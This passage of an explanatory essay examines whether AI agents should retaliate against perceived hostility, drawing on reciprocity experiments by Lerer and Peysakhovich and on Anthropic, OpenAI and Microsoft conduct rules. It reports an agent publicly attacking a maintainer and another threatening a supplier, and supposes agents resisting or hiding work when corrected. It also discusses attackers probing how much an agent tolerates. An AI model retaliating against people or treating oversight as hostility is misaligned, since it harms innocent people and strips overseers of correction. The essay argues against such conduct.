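The case for retaliation carries over less well to AI agents. Punishment deters a partner only if they expect to meet the same player again and connect the punishment with the offence. Many people use an agent once, or can open a new conversation with an agent that remembers nothing of the last one, so retaliating against them does harm and little to deter them. An agent that orders from the same supplier every week is much closer to the repeated games Axelrod studied.

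The game also gives both players the same moves and payoffs, so a defection hurts either player equally. Between an agent and a person, "the same in return" has no clear meaning. The matplotlib agent could respond to a closed submission with a public attack at almost no harm to itself, while Shambaugh had no comparable way to hurt it. In other settings the person has more power, because they can withdraw the agent's access or replace it.

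Unlike a player in the game, who bears the consequences of its own moves, an agent usually acts for someone else. If Haiku's threats had driven the supplier away, the owner of the business would have lost the supplier. The owner should therefore decide whether a feud is worth having. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that it doesn't want its models to pursue even the goal of benefiting humanity on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of its published rules and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. An agent that pursued its own grievance would fit badly into that arrangement.

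When Ben misreads Ann, other pairs of players are unaffected, but copies of one AI model tend to misread the same message in the same way. Suppose a model handles a million conversations a day, and one in 100,000 contains a harmless phrase that it always takes for a threat. It will wrongly treat about ten people a day as hostile. Asking another copy to check the reading won't help much, because it is likely to make the same mistake. On the other hand, a developer who finds the fault can correct every copy at once.

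Every repair described so far also relies on later rounds to make up for a mistaken punishment. Later rounds can't make up for a false accusation that gets someone fired, or for an attack on a city like the accidental ones in Payne's simulations. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm if the other party really is hostile. In both cases, there is a good argument for a response that the agent can undo. Holding a payment for a day protects a business from a dishonest supplier, and it harms an honest one far less than a report to the police would.

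Neither player in the prisoner's dilemma has authority over the other, but people do have authority to correct or stop an AI agent. A reciprocal agent could easily mistake such an intervention for a defection, because it loses the points it was about to earn. If it retaliates by resisting or hiding its work, nobody can correct its errors, including the error of thinking that its supervisors are hostile. An agent should therefore not treat legitimate correction as a move in the game.

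### Learning agents that tolerate small offences

Those are arguments rather than experimental results, but researchers have also built and tested agents that reciprocate with some tolerance in games more complicated than the prisoner's dilemma. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) used video games in which no single button press counts as defecting. They trained their agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

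They first trained two ways of playing. For the cooperative one, each player received the sum of both players' rewards. For the selfish one, each received only its own. Their agent, which they called approximate Markov tit-for-tat or amTFT, then switched between the two:

1. It starts by playing cooperatively.
2. When its partner makes a move that the cooperative way of playing would not have produced, it simulates the game with and without that move to estimate how much the partner gained.
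3. It adds the gain to a running total and keeps cooperating until the total passes a threshold.
4. It then plays selfishly for just long enough to cost the partner more than the partner gained. After that it clears the total and cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

With the payoffs used here, a player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator. If the threshold is 3, amTFT doesn't punish the first defection but does punish after the second, when the total gain reaches 4. The partner loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection compared with cooperation. If the partner has to lose at least 20% more than it gained, the punishment lasts three rounds.

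Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in a game called Coins, where two players move around a small board picking up coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. They compared amTFT with a version of grim trigger that permanently switched to selfish play after any departure from its own standard of cooperation.

| Strategy | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a selfish player, compared with playing selfishly | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
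|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Grim trigger punished innocent conduct because it treated every unfamiliar move as a defection, and a partner can cooperate in many slightly different ways. Two grim trigger players did no better than two selfish ones. amTFT instead kept a total of what its partner had gained, and harmless but unfamiliar moves added nothing to that total on average. Only amTFT gave its partner a reason to cooperate. A selfish program that learned by playing against amTFT also ended up cooperating, whereas one that learned against an unconditional cooperator ended up exploiting it.

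The running total still counts a punishment the same way as an offence. Suppose that Ann and Ben both use amTFT with the settings above, and Ben has defected twice by accident. Ann starts three rounds of punishment. After two of them, Ben's own total passes the threshold, so he starts three rounds of his own, which make Ann start punishing again. The tolerance therefore delays the feud but doesn't end it, and each player then averages 2.2 points a round, slightly less than in tit-for-tat's retaliation cycle. Such feuds can't have lowered scores much in Coins, since two amTFT players scored almost as much as two unconditional cooperators.

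In a second paper, *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) built an agent that does not need to see its partner's moves because it uses only its own accumulated payoff. It cooperates while its average payoff stays above a threshold, set between what it would earn from mutual cooperation and what it would earn if a defector exploited it. In the prisoner's dilemma those payoffs are 3 and 0, so an agent that sets its threshold a tenth of the way from 3 to 0 will cooperate while it averages more than 2.7 points.

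This kind of tolerance grows as mutual cooperation continues. With a threshold of 2.7, the agent overlooks one defection after ten rounds of mutual cooperation, and eleven defections in a row after a hundred rounds. For games of limited length, Peysakhovich and Lerer calculated the threshold from simulated matches and allowed for bad luck. A more lenient threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more defectors.

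In one test, the agent played a game in which two players fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish swim across and become more valuable, so a cooperative player leaves them alone. The agent kept cooperating with cooperative partners and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting it, although it never saw what its partners did.

The payoff-judging agent failed when harm was rare but severe. In a version of the video game Pong where a player who scored gained 1 point and the other player lost 2, it did about as well as amTFT. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the loss to 20 points with a one-in-ten chance, which is the same on average. Over 1,000 time steps, a partner playing selfishly now earned 5.7 points more than a cooperating one against the payoff-judging agent, but still 2.5 points less against amTFT. An agent that reacts only after damage occurs may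 learn of a dangerous act too late.

An agent that judges others by results can also punish the innocent. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of someone who chooses a die that will probably split some money fairly, but rolls an unfair split. Their agent would treat this person as a defector. They note that people in experiments also rely heavily on the roll and less on the choice of die. The agent would make the same mistake with human oversight. If an operator paused it and its rewards stopped, its average would fall below the threshold and it would start to play selfishly.

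Peysakhovich and Lerer concluded that agents need to combine evidence about intentions with evidence about outcomes. Their agents were small neural networks that learned one game from scratch. Neither experiment included a person, so we can't use the scores to predict how a language model would treat people.

### Punishing, declining and checking

All of these agents can respond to an offence only by playing selfishly, which both protects them and hurts the partner. Outside such games an agent can often do one without the other. Punishing means imposing a cost on someone because of what they seem to have done. Declining means refusing a request or ending the interaction, and checking means getting more information before choosing. Their costs depend on whether the suspicion was right:

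| Response | If the person was innocent | If the person was hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Punish | They suffer undeserved harm and may strike back | It may deter them, if they expect to return |
| Decline | They lose the agent's help, perhaps only briefly | This attempt fails, but they can try again |
| Ask or check | They lose a little time | They get time to act and a chance to lie |

The best response depends on how likely the person is to be hostile, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that carrying on with a hostile person does 100 points of harm, counting harm to anyone, and that wrongly declining to help an innocent person does 10. Checking does 1 point of harm and gives the right answer nine times in ten, and the agent then helps anyone who passes and declines the rest. Carrying on without checking is best if the chance of hostility is below about 2%, checking is best from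 there to about 42%, and declining without checking is best above that.

Punishing can improve on declining only through deterrence, because declining already prevents the 100 points of harm. If deterring a hostile person is worth 20 points and punishing an innocent one does 50 points of harm, punishing is better than declining only when the chance of hostility is above 67%. If the person will never come back, deterrence is worth nothing, so punishing is never better.

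This calculation assumes the agent can decline. A firm that depends on one supplier can't easily leave, and it may need some threat to hold the supplier to an agreement. Checking must also be quick enough to finish before the harm occurs, and it works best when it doesn't rely on the suspect's word.

### What developers tell their models to do

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, 2025). The models may do this if the user asks, or as a last resort when abuse persists after several attempts to redirect the conversation. They should not do it when someone may be about to harm themselves or others.

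This is leniency followed by a mild response. The person can't send new messages in the old conversation, but they can start another immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there. A mistake therefore does little harm to an innocent person, and the exception covers the people it might seriously harm. For the same reasons, the rule does little to deter abuse. Anthropic introduced it mainly in case its models have welfare that needs protecting, not to teach users to behave. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes an informal trial that failed to get Claude to end a conversation. One attempt isn't enough to show how often the model ends conversations it should continue, or continues ones it should end.

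OpenAI's approach to ambiguous requests relies more on checking. In the 2024 first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told models to assume best intentions and ask clarifying questions when necessary, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reports that a model should now check when it expects that people might not endorse their own request on reflection, and should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. The revision also adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

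Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, partly resembles the comparison above. Models should respond in proportion to the likelihood and severity of possible harm, consider whether it is reversible, and weigh it against the harm of refusing legitimate requests. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) adds that models must respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model that can finish a task only by breaking a rule should fail the task. An agent that could get its code accepted only by breaking a rule would therefore have to leave it unaccepted.

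These provisions have models ask, refuse, stop or accept correction, and none of them calls for retaliation. But they describe what developers want and aren't evidence of what models do. Microsoft had not trained any model on its draft when the draft was published. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that the company also concedes that models may behave differently in ambiguous or novel situations. Cases of suspected hostility are often both ambiguous and novel.

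### What if attackers pose as innocent?

Anyone who wants to misuse a forgiving agent has a reason to look like a confused beginner or an honest customer, and will try to learn how much the agent tolerates. Against amTFT with a threshold of 3, a partner in the prisoner's dilemma gets away with only one defection, because the punishment for a second takes away more than both defections gained. The payoff-judging agent is easier to exploit in a long game. With a threshold of 2.7, its partner can defect in just under a tenth of the rounds indefinitely and average almost 3.2 points, compared with 3 for honest cooperation. Generous tit-for-tat has a similar limit, since cheating becomes profitable if it forgives more than one defection in three.

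Forgiveness is easier to exploit when an agent remembers nothing between conversations. If it forgives one offence per conversation, an attacker who opens 1,000 conversations gets 1,000 attempts without punishment, and no copy of the agent sees enough of them to detect a pattern.

Liars also make checking less useful, and a check that every hostile person passes is useless. In the example with invented numbers, suppose hostile people pass the check half the time instead of one time in ten. Checking is then the best response only when the chance of hostility is between about 4% and 14%. Above that range, the agent should decline without asking.

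The objection is strong against unlimited tolerance, but it doesn't show that agents should retaliate. Most punishments will miss an attacker who can return under a new name but still reach an innocent person who uses their own. Some attackers also don't care what happens to them. Peysakhovich and Lerer say that their agent offers no general guarantee against adversaries who set out to destroy value, rather than selfish partners who cheat for gain. The threat of a lower payoff gives such adversaries no reason to stop.

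An agent can instead limit the harm that anyone could do through it. It can refuse a dangerous step whoever asks, pay for goods only when they arrive, and work with as little access as the task requires, which is also a rule in Microsoft's draft. These precautions apply to everyone, so they don't depend on reading anyone's intentions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 lost money to scam suppliers in the vending simulation. It would have lost less by paying on delivery where suppliers allowed it, without having to accuse anyone.

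Precautions have drawbacks. Refusing to help write code that exploits a flaw, for example, can obstruct security researchers, who sometimes need such code. Microsoft's draft allows this help for authorised defensive work, which gives attackers a reason to pose as defenders. Refusal also leaves an attacker free to keep trying until something works. People can provide some of the deterrence that refusal lacks by closing accounts or going to court, and they can investigate first, using evidence from many conversations that no single copy of the agent has seen.

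This reply to the objection is also an untested argument. A direct test would give some agents the power to retaliate and limit others to checking and declining, then have both groups deal with honest partners and disguised attackers. It would measure how much harm the attackers did and how much the honest partners suffered.
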